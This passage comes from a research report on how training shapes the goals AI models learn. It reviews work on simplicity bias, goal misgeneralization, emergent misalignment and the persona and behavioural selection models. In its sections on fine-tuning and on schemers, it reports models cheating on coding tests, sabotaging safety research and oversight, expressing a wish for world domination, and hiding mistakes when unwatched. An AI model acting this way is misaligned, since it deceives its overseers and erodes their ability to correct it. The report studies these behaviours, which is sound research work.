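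Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They trained networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, to sort small pictures into ten classes. Drawing random weights until a network fits 600 pictures would take far too long, so they used a program that moved through the possible settings by changing a few weights at a time. The program was biased against combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The amount of bias needed to visit every combination equally often shows how many settings have each one.

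The results for the smallest network, on handwritten digits, are typical:

| Training pictures | Test accuracy of typical random weights that fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank as the data grew, though not always steadily. In a deeper network it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. With 600 pictures, it ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points across the three networks and two sets of pictures. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the space of solutions matters more as data accumulate, while gradient descent adds its own bias when data are scarce. They warn that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones. Still, the study is evidence against treating training as a random draw, especially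 where few training examples bear on the choice between two solutions. This may be true of the choice between two goals that earn the same reward.

### Shortcuts first

The earlier example of a proxy that was 50 bits shorter than the true rule assumed a learner that minimises total description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks do this. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Each digit also had a colour that often, but not always, matched the answer. Colour was easier to use than shape but less reliable, so the theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have many.

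To predict where the switch would happen, the team needed the description length of each rule. They trained separate networks on pictures in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra errors, in bits, that each network made before learning the feature. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. When the team varied the reliability and complexity of the features, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would be perfect. However, the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

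Part of this result is unsurprising, because if "simple" means "quick for this kind of network to learn", networks are bound to learn simple rules quickly. But the team measured each feature in isolation and correctly predicted which one would win when they competed, which the definition alone doesn't guarantee.

In another version of the task, more data led the networks away from the intended rule. The pictures came from several sources, and a small watermark on each showed which one. A network could predict the answers better by memorising the watermarks than by using shape alone, but it would then fail on pictures from a new source. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. They needed more data to switch when there were more patterns to memorise. The bias towards simplicity had favoured the intended rule, but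 the networks abandoned it because it was not the best predictor of the training labels. An honest goal would be in a similar position if developers sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Simple by which measure?

Much of the work on *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models, instead measures simplicity by *sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would change a function's output if flipped one at a time. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time.

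Sensitivity and description length can rank the same functions in opposite orders of simplicity. A *parity* function gives 1 if the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. Parity is very simple by description length: with 20 input bits, specifying which ones count takes only 20 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary function takes about a million. But when all 20 count, flipping any one of them changes the output, so the sensitivity is 20, the highest possible, compared with an average of about 10 for an arbitrary function.

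*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several other definitions of simplicity that researchers have used. One is the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, and another is the smallest number of parameters a network needs to learn the function. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases. They may agree for pictures, but nobody has checked whether they do for goals.

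Even with pictures, the choice of measure matters in larger models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which match pictures with text. They adjusted the models in ways that should strengthen the bias towards simplicity. In one model, an existing measure based on sensitivity stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while their own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but a weaker bias often gave better resistance to pictures altered by an attacker.

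### When more data slows a transformer down

Paren compared transformers with plain layered networks on parity functions, in over 50,000 training runs. The transformers did better with wrong labels but worse when a parity function involved many bits. Paren cautions against treating this as a direct comparison, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings.

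In one experiment, extra data slowed a transformer's training without favouring a wrong answer, though the first results resembled Felsenstein's. Trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples of an 18-bit parity problem, the transformer got 75.7 per cent of new cases right. With 80,000 examples it got 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing, but it had hardly begun to learn and got only 50.6 per cent of its training examples right. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer got a perfect score with 80,000 examples.

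Paren also tested which features the networks would learn to use. In one experiment, five easy features each matched the label 60 per cent of the time, while a harder one always did. With 8,000 examples, both types of network usually failed to use the harder feature once it involved ten or more bits, although they fitted their training data almost perfectly. In a milder test with only two features, both types learned to use the better one in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. More data and more training can correct the reliance on easy features, though slowly.

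### Trapped by noise

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that more data may not fix. They gave each string of bits its correct label, then flipped some of the bits at random and trained a network on the damaged strings with the original labels. They tested whether the network would learn the function that gives the correct labels for undamaged strings.

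Transformers trained on damaged strings learned the function that produced the labels when it was parity or a majority vote among an odd number of bits. These functions are unusual because each is also the best predictor of the labels from damaged strings. For most functions, the best predictor is a different, simpler function. In tests on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few bits, transformers generally failed to learn the function. They still came close to the best possible accuracy on new damaged strings, so tests on such data would not have revealed the failure.

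An invented example shows why. The correct label is 1 only if two random bits are both 1, but each bit has a 30 per cent chance of being flipped before the learner sees it. When the learner sees two 1s, both are genuine only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so 0 is still the better guess. Always answering 0 is wrong in 25 per cent of cases, while applying the correct rule to the bits the learner sees is wrong in 25.5 per cent. In a sample of 100 cases, the correct rule still makes fewer errors by luck about two times in five. With 100,000 cases, that happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

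So a learner that only counts errors becomes more certain of the wrong rule as data accumulate, much as parsimony does with long branches. But a learner that knew how often bits flip could work out the correct rule from the same data, in which the label is 1 in 49 per cent of cases when the learner sees two 1s, 21 per cent when it sees one, and 9 per cent when it sees none. Likelihood similarly finds the true tree in Felsenstein's case by allowing for fast change.

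The cause is different, however. Parsimony goes wrong because it prefers fewer changes, but in the two-bit example even a learner with no preference for simplicity would settle on "always answer 0", because that rule predicts the labels best. To isolate the effect of simplicity, Peters and colleagues constructed a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the damaged data about equally well. Transformers converged on the less sensitive function, while LSTMs overfitted the training data and learned neither. When the training score also rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was about the right size.

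This is the closest parallel in machine learning to a method that converges on a wrong answer because it favours simplicity, but the parallel is only partial. The error requires a lot of noise, which natural data may not have. In the two-bit example, the correct rule becomes the better predictor once the flip rate drops below about 29 per cent. Developers could also expose the error by testing the network on undamaged strings, if they had any.

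### A missing theorem

People often take the success of neural networks as evidence that simplicity works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this inference relies on an unstated change in what "simple" describes. Classical learning theory does contain a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns *classes* of rules. A class is simple in this sense if it has low capacity, meaning that its rules can't fit just any set of labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data every rule in the class will probably have about the same error on new examples as on the training examples.

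The individual rules need not be simple, as the earlier calculation with a list of a million rules showed. A class with few parameters is not necessarily simple either. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but its capacity is infinite, because a suitable α can reproduce any pattern of labels on a well-chosen set of points.

Modern networks don't meet the theorem's condition. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard data set random labels, and found that networks could fit these almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the real labels. Because they can fit random labels, the class of functions they can reach has a high capacity. Many researchers now explain the networks' success by saying that training selects a simple *individual* function from all those that fit.

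Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. They think one is unlikely, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The nearest candidates are guarantees for networks that compress well, but these are useful only if the functions that fit real data happen to be compressible. They say the newer explanations appeal to simplicity where older ones relied on a theorem.

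One possible answer is that networks got worse when Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in experiments. This is good evidence that the bias causes good generalisation on simple targets, but it doesn't explain why the targets people care about should be simple, and the bias was little help on complex ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including that the world is simple, that people collect data in ways that make patterns easy to find, and that the bias suits only certain subjects, such as photographs, but they don't endorse any of them.

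The argument about AI goals requires only that training tends to produce simple ones, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the objection adds to Carlsmith's doubts about inferring that tendency from networks' success at prediction, because networks that do well with photographs may only have a bias that suits photographs.

### From small functions to goals

A bias measured on small functions is weak evidence about the motivations of a large agent. Most of these experiments used strings of bits or small pictures, and supplied a correct label for every example. An AI agent may instead learn first from a huge body of text and then practise long tasks for reward. Nobody has shown that, under those conditions, each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its probability.

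Mingard and colleagues (2020) treated two networks as having learned the same function if they gave the same answers on a set of test examples. By that standard, an honest model and a schemer that passes every test are the same function. They have the same measured simplicity and the same probability, so the measurement can't show which one training favours. Comparing their goals would require measuring the mechanism that produces the answers, or considering situations in which the two would behave differently.

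A recent theorem does cover every possible input. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. The proof concerns an idealised transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and stores its weights with limited precision. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total weight size needed to compute that function, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. A training process that found the smallest weights consistent with the data would therefore favour short programs.

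Gradient descent may not find those weights, and Musat thinks that networks with random weights are unlikely to follow the same rule. The theorem is also too coarse to settle a dispute about goals, because it fixes only a ratio, and only in the limit. For a program of a billion bits, a discrepancy of 0.01% is 100,000 bits, while Carlsmith estimated that a schemer would likely save at most 50 bits.

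Earlier training also changes what is simple. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned from varied data needs fewer additional bits to learn a complex rule. If so, a model that has picked up the concept of honesty from text might need little further learning to adopt it as a goal, as Kirk argued. Researchers could adapt Marty and colleagues' method to test this, by counting how many examples it takes to train each goal into the same model. That could work for goals that lead to different behaviour in training, such as collecting gold coins and collecting gold objects of every kind. It could not compare an honest goal with a schemer's, because examples that an honest model and a schemer handle identically can't train in one goal rather than the other.

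## What have experiments shown about the goals models learn?

Training examples can't distinguish an honest goal from a perfect schemer's, but researchers can study an easier case. They train a model on examples where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then test it in situations where they lead to different behaviour. The result shows which goal training favoured, though not necessarily why.

### The agents that ran past the coin

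CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of those coins were probably just in the agent's path.

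When the coin is always at the far right, reaching the coin and running right earn the same reward, so adding more such levels cannot separate the two goals. But putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

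Nobody measured how simple the goals were in these experiments, though the results are often taken as evidence that the simpler goal wins. Langosco and colleagues say only that running right appears to be easier to learn. They suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. The second reason fits another of their games, in which agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. After training in mazes with few keys, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, even in mazes with far more keys than chests. Collecting keys isn't obviously a simpler goal than opening chests, but it gives an agent more frequent feedback.

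It is also hard to say exactly what the CoinRun agents had learned. Each had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The second component's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the team made the wall passable, the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. The two components had learned different proxies in the same training run, so the agents had no single learned goal whose simplicity anyone could have calculated.

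### From insecure code to general malice

Language models provide a more relevant test, because they have already learned a lot about human goals before developers train them for a particular job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised data set, in this case 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

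The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also produced the effect. A reward is only a number and contains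 far less information than a written answer, so the team concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify". They suspected that the model already contained some representation of it.

The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code.

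### The general solution and the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers only to medical questions, or to give them in general. Both rules fit the training data. On a simple view of description length, the general rule should be more probable because it doesn't need a condition limiting it to medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general rule takes 10 bits to describe and the condition takes 8 more. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the general rule is 256 times as probable, and further medical examples won't change that ratio.

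In a follow-up, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. The comparison is better evidence than the outcome of training alone because it identifies a property that might explain the outcome.

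However, neither efficiency nor stability is the same as description length in bits. If a stable solution is one that small disturbances don't spoil, stability is closer to the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The finding therefore supports a preference for the general solution but doesn't show that this solution has the shorter description. Both measures may also depend on what the model had learned before.

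Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. The workshop abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules. None produced a model that fitted the training data as well as another while behaving clearly better elsewhere. This result would be expected if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but changing the schedule is a limited way to search for it. The team notes that all the runs may have ended up at the same solution.

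Developers could instead add examples on which the two rules disagree, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. For a model that is learning to give bad medical advice, such examples would be good answers to other questions. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in this data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the test, because longer test questions substantially change the measured rate of misalignment. This is also a reason to be careful when comparing rates from different studies.

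### Was the villain already there?

The general solution may be easy to learn because it is simple in itself, or because the model had already learned most of it during pretraining, the earlier training on a huge body of text. Several studies support the second explanation.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into millions of features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for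 text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening just one of these features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful training. He gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When he blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

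This is strong evidence that fine-tuning used something already in the model. It does not show that the model would have learned the narrow rule without the pattern, because blocking the pattern also stopped it from learning the bad behaviour it was trained on. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley's contrast between the two uses of insecure code. In his runs, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

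Nadaf also tested whether the weights could move towards misalignment without making the model's other predictions worse, an idea related to the local learning coefficient. Training could easily drift along such a "flat" direction. He found no flat direction, and the directions associated with the persona were about seven times as steeply curved as random ones. This counts against one simplicity explanation, though he measured the model before fine-tuning and not the general and narrow solutions themselves.

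However, a narrow change may spread to other subjects even without pretraining on stories. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language that contained no characters or morals. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, and the team arbitrarily labelled one kind "misaligned". They trained the network to give the other kind, then fine-tuned it on "misaligned" answers to one task in one subject. The change spread to other subjects.

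For the easiest task, the share of "misaligned" answers in the pretraining data made little difference. These answers spread to between 15 and 18 per cent of cases in other subjects, whether they had made up 32.5 per cent of the data or all of it. For the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7 to 15 per cent over the same range. Ordinary generalisation therefore seems to explain some of the spread, and earlier exposure seems to explain more of it when the task is hard. But the network had always been trained on plenty of both kinds of answer, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a network trained without the "misaligned" kind.

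*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on chemistry answers from a public website caused some broad misalignment even when the answers were those with the most votes, although the least popular answers caused more. But lost safety training can't explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found that it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

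Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training changes what is simple for a network. If so, simplicity and pretraining are compatible explanations of the goals a model learns. A model that can already imitate a villain, for example, may need few extra bits to become one. The simplicity account then fits the evidence but is harder to use, because a forecaster can't tell which goal is simpler for the network from how complicated each one sounds in English.

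### How general is the general solution?

The fine-tuned models didn't learn the rule "always be harmful" either. Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations, then tested each model on all 12. The bad behaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. Models trained to tutor badly were more misaligned on tutoring questions than models trained to criticise badly, whatever the subject.

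Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads from the fine-tuning questions to other questions according to the ordinary similarity between them. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the fine-tuning questions. The nearer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

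Li and colleagues also doubt that a single evil persona explains all these cases. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced very similar internal changes, but the changes from insecure code had almost nothing in common with either. Removing the pattern associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent.

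Another of their arguments is weaker. When they told ordinary models to act evil, harm no longer depended on distance on average, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different. But the models varied widely, with a correlation of −0.66 in one, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. The harm scores also came from an AI model, and their correlation with human scores was only about 0.6.

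The evidence that learned behavior spreads to similar requests is still good enough to complicate the choice between a general goal and a narrow one. Training seems to have produced a tendency that is strongest in familiar kinds of request and weaker in others. The toy calculation above left out this possibility because it considered only two rules.

### Motives that earn the same reward

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, is a way to predict an AI's motives from its training process. A forecaster works out what an AI with a given motive would do in training, then estimates how much those actions would help the motive survive into *deployment*, when people use the finished AI.

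Suppose a coding AI earns reward for every automated test its program passes, and some of the tests are wrong. An AI that wants to write correct programs will fail the faulty tests and lose reward. An AI that wants reward will pass them by whatever means it can. A schemer will do the same, because good scores help it reach deployment with its goal intact. An AI with a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reviewer in another, could score equally well.

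Since these three kinds of AI can score equally well, the prediction depends on what the model calls implicit priors, which include every influence on the outcome other than reward:

| Motive | What the AI pursues | What favours it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward itself | One goal covers every situation | Developers may notice it and train it away |
| Scheming | A long-term result that needs power | One goal covers every situation, and many different goals would do | It needs extra reasoning about how to reach the goal |
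| A mixture of narrower motives | Whatever earns reward in each setting | Habits are quick to carry out | It has many parts and may fail in new situations |

Simplicity is a reason to expect one goal instead of many, since a single goal may take fewer parameters. It doesn't decide between a reward-seeker and a schemer, because each has one goal. Redwood Research notes that only the schemer needs to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that condition, it may gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. On the other hand, the number of possible schemers is a reason to expect a schemer. The model doesn't include weights for these considerations, so it organises the simplicity argument without supplying the missing measurements.

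Reward-seekers and schemers should respond differently to the "honest tests" proposed by Redwood Research, in which developers give an AI real control over its own reward inside a sealed-off system. A reward-seeker should take the maximum reward even though this exposes it. A schemer should decline, because exposure might prevent its deployment. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and an AI that declines the reward might be honest or a schemer. Redwood Research also warns that training away reward-seekers whenever a test exposes them could select for motives that are harder to detect.

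Experiments so far lend some support to the mixture. In CoinRun, two parts of one agent learned different proxies, and emergent misalignment varies with the task and format of the request. But these systems had little or no ability to reason about their own training, an ability that both reward-seekers and schemers would need. According to the model, narrow habits should become less adequate as AIs are trained on more varied tasks, because an AI with a broader goal can work out what to do in new situations.

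### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, gives a different account. Because predicting text requires a network to imitate the people and fictional characters who appear in it, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. In their view, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on answers that contain such flaws makes the Assistant more like that person in other ways too.

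This explains why the educational version of the insecure code did less harm in Betley's study. A teacher who supplies flawed code for a lesson isn't malicious. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, gives a similar example. Training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led the model to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When it was explicitly instructed to cheat, it no longer expressed that desire.

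The behavioural selection model can also explain why the remedy works. If the instructions ask for cheating, an AI that simply follows instructions earns as much reward as one that seeks reward for its own sake, so training no longer works against the obedient AI. The persona and behavioural accounts differ over why the unrequested cheating led to talk of world domination. The persona account predicts this from what people who cheat are like, while the behavioural account has to attribute it to the implicit priors, which include the influence of pretraining.

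The persona account also predicts that dangerous motives will look familiar, such as ambition, resentment or paranoia. A pure preference for short goals would predict something more like "maximize hydrogen". Marks and colleagues began a reply for an earlier Claude model with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. This goal resembles "maximize hydrogen", but the model probably learned it from its training text, since paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Nothing in the model's later training is likely to have rewarded that goal.

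Simplicity has a smaller role in this account, as a reason to expect training to reuse characters the network can already imitate. A network that can imitate many people would need only a modest adjustment to imitate a helpful one, while building a separate system for pursuing goals would take much more. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates. Their argument depends on the size of the change to an existing network, as does Hubinger's argument that extending a proxy goal further into the future is a small step. Marks and colleagues don't measure the size of either change, and they present the preference for reuse as likely but not proven.

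The theory's flexibility makes it hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model makes a mistake no person would make, such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the network is trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. That may be right, but a critic could ask what behaviour would count against the theory. Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment fades with distance is a better challenge, since a thoroughly malicious character should be malicious about everything. A defender could answer that the training created a character who is harmful mainly when giving advice, but would then need to explain why that character was easier to learn than a simpler, thoroughly malicious one.

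One result from Marks and colleagues doesn't fit well with the idea that later training changes only what a model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked, and had the model continue the user's words rather than reply as the Assistant. In one version, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before its later training, the same network had typically treated the two results as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

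More intensive reinforcement learning could further weaken the persona theory. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights, without any human text from which to learn a character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the theory is already incomplete and will remain so for future systems. Marks and colleagues accept that it may become less useful as developers do more of this training, but report that they had not noticed its predictions getting worse, even though developers did much more of it in 2025.

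## Which lessons from phylogenetics carry over to learned AI goals?

This report's mapping between phylogenetics and learned AI goals is original. A model's behaviour in different settings corresponds to the characters that biologists compare across species. The goals or habits behind that behaviour correspond to the species' ancestry, training to evolution, and a person forecasting the model's goals to the biologist.

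### The same behaviour in two settings

Condition A is that the same observation can easily arise several times independently. It holds for behaviour that training rewards, but usually not for other behaviour.

Suppose a model hides its mistakes in two unrelated tasks, writing code and summarising medical records. Either a single goal, such as appearing competent, or two separately learned habits could explain this. Counting causes favours the single goal, just as parsimony favours one evolutionary change over two, but the strength of the evidence depends on how common the behaviour is.

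Let p be the probability of the behaviour in each setting. If the habits are independent, the model has both with probability p². If a single goal produces the behaviour either in both settings or in neither, the probability of seeing it in both is p. The single goal therefore makes the match more probable by a factor of

p / p² = 1/p

If the behaviour is rare, with a probability of 0.1 in each setting, the factor is 10. If reward has made it common, with a probability of 0.9, the factor is 1.11. A forecaster who gave the single goal a 20 per cent chance beforehand should raise this to about 71 per cent in the first case, but only to about 22 per cent in the second.

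Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, derive the same factor for two species that share a trait and may have a very recent common ancestor. They wanted to test Darwin's principle that adaptive features are "almost valueless" as evidence of kinship because unrelated animals can adapt to similar conditions. Whales and fish, for example, have similar shapes because both swim. A biologist therefore has to judge whether selection favoured a trait in both lineages before deciding how much evidence a match provides, as the National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010) explains. In training, reward plays the part of selection, so a forecaster has to judge whether reward favoured the behaviour in both settings.

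A single goal may also produce the behaviour less reliably. Sober and Steel's formula for more distant ancestors covers this case if we let c measure how closely the goal ties the two behaviours together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. The factor is then 1 + c(1 − p)/p:

| Probability of the behaviour in each setting | Perfect connection (c = 1) | Weaker connection (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
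| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

Seeing the behaviour in more settings adds evidence, but slowly. If the connection is perfect and the behaviour has a probability of 0.9, it would have to appear in 23 unrelated settings to provide as much evidence as a single match in a behaviour with a probability of 0.1.

Sober and Steel found that similarities that selection works against are better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones. Likewise, the best evidence of a single goal should be behaviour that appears in several settings even though training discourages it. Emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also give malicious answers to general questions, comes close to this. Nobody rewarded the models for those answers, and ordinary models rarely give them, so it is very unlikely that a model learned the habit separately while learning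 to write insecure code. However, the common cause could be something other than a goal, such as a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining, or just the similarity between different requests.

Darwin's principle has an exception that also seems to carry over. Almost all living things use the same genetic code, and biologists consider this strong evidence of common ancestry even though the code is useful. Sober and Steel explain this by *stabilising selection*, which preserves a trait that a lineage already has. In their model, if a trait has 100 equally probable states and selection halves the rate of change, a match can be evidence up to 5.5 times as strong as it would be without selection. The equivalent in AI might be a model that passes tests in two settings with the same peculiar trick, when a hundred others would have worked. Any of those tricks would have earned the reward,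 so reward doesn't explain why the model uses the same one in both settings.

A schemer is harder to fit into this framework. Sober and Steel assume that a trait in a common ancestor changes the probability of that trait in the same direction for both descendants. They give an example where this fails, and a match between two species supports separate ancestry about 13 times as strongly as common ancestry. The assumption could also fail for a schemer, because the same goal might lead it to admit mistakes when people are watching and hide them when they are not. A schemer could therefore have a single goal even if it behaves differently in two settings, and matching behaviour isn't always evidence for a single goal.

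### Does gradient descent count in bits?

We don't know whether condition B holds for the goals of large language models, that is, whether a count of steps or bits fails to track a goal's probability. In the smallest networks researchers have studied, each extra bit roughly halved a function's probability. But an experiment with simple agents shows that a count of bits can favour the wrong feature.

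Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. An agent trained to find red crosses might then pursue crosses of any colour or red objects of any shape. The first training goals came in three colours and four shapes, so specifying a colour takes about 1.6 bits and specifying a shape takes 2. Colour is slightly simpler by this measure, but the agents' choices generally depended more on shape.

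Brown and Young note that this agrees with earlier research on convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. In Hubinger's example of objects that differ in both colour and shape, a network relied on colour instead. One could call the feature the network relied on "simpler" in each case, but only after seeing which feature that was.

A goal's probability can also depend on what the agent learned before, which a count of bits in the final goal leaves out. In the maze experiment, agents that learned to value a feature in one stage of training still valued it somewhat after a second stage that didn't reward it. If the goals in the two stages shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature in the second goal less than they otherwise would have.

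It also leaves out whether a model ever tries the behaviour that a goal would produce. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering some forms of cheating that would have earned them more reward. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that some motives may spread because models with them improve faster. For instance, a model that reasons explicitly about reward may be bad at getting it at first but more likely to find strategies that work. The length of a goal has little to do with whether a model discovers the behaviour or how fast it improves.

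Musat's theorem connecting small weights to short programs doesn't settle the matter. It shows that minimising the weights gives nearly the same trade-off as Solomonoff's prior, but only if developers adjust the strength of weight decay to the task's complexity and training finds the best possible weights. Developers can't calculate the right strength for a task as complicated as being honest.

### When is one goal simpler than many habits?

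Condition C, that the verdict changes with what one counts, clearly holds for learned goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general goal takes 200 bits, including the machinery for working out how to pursue it, while a habit that works in only one setting takes 30. Habits for five settings take 150 bits, less than the general goal, but habits for 20 settings take 600. If pretraining has already supplied the machinery and the goal itself adds only 20 bits, the general goal is shorter even in a single setting. But if we count the steps of reasoning behind each answer instead of bits, the habits may be simpler however many settings there are.

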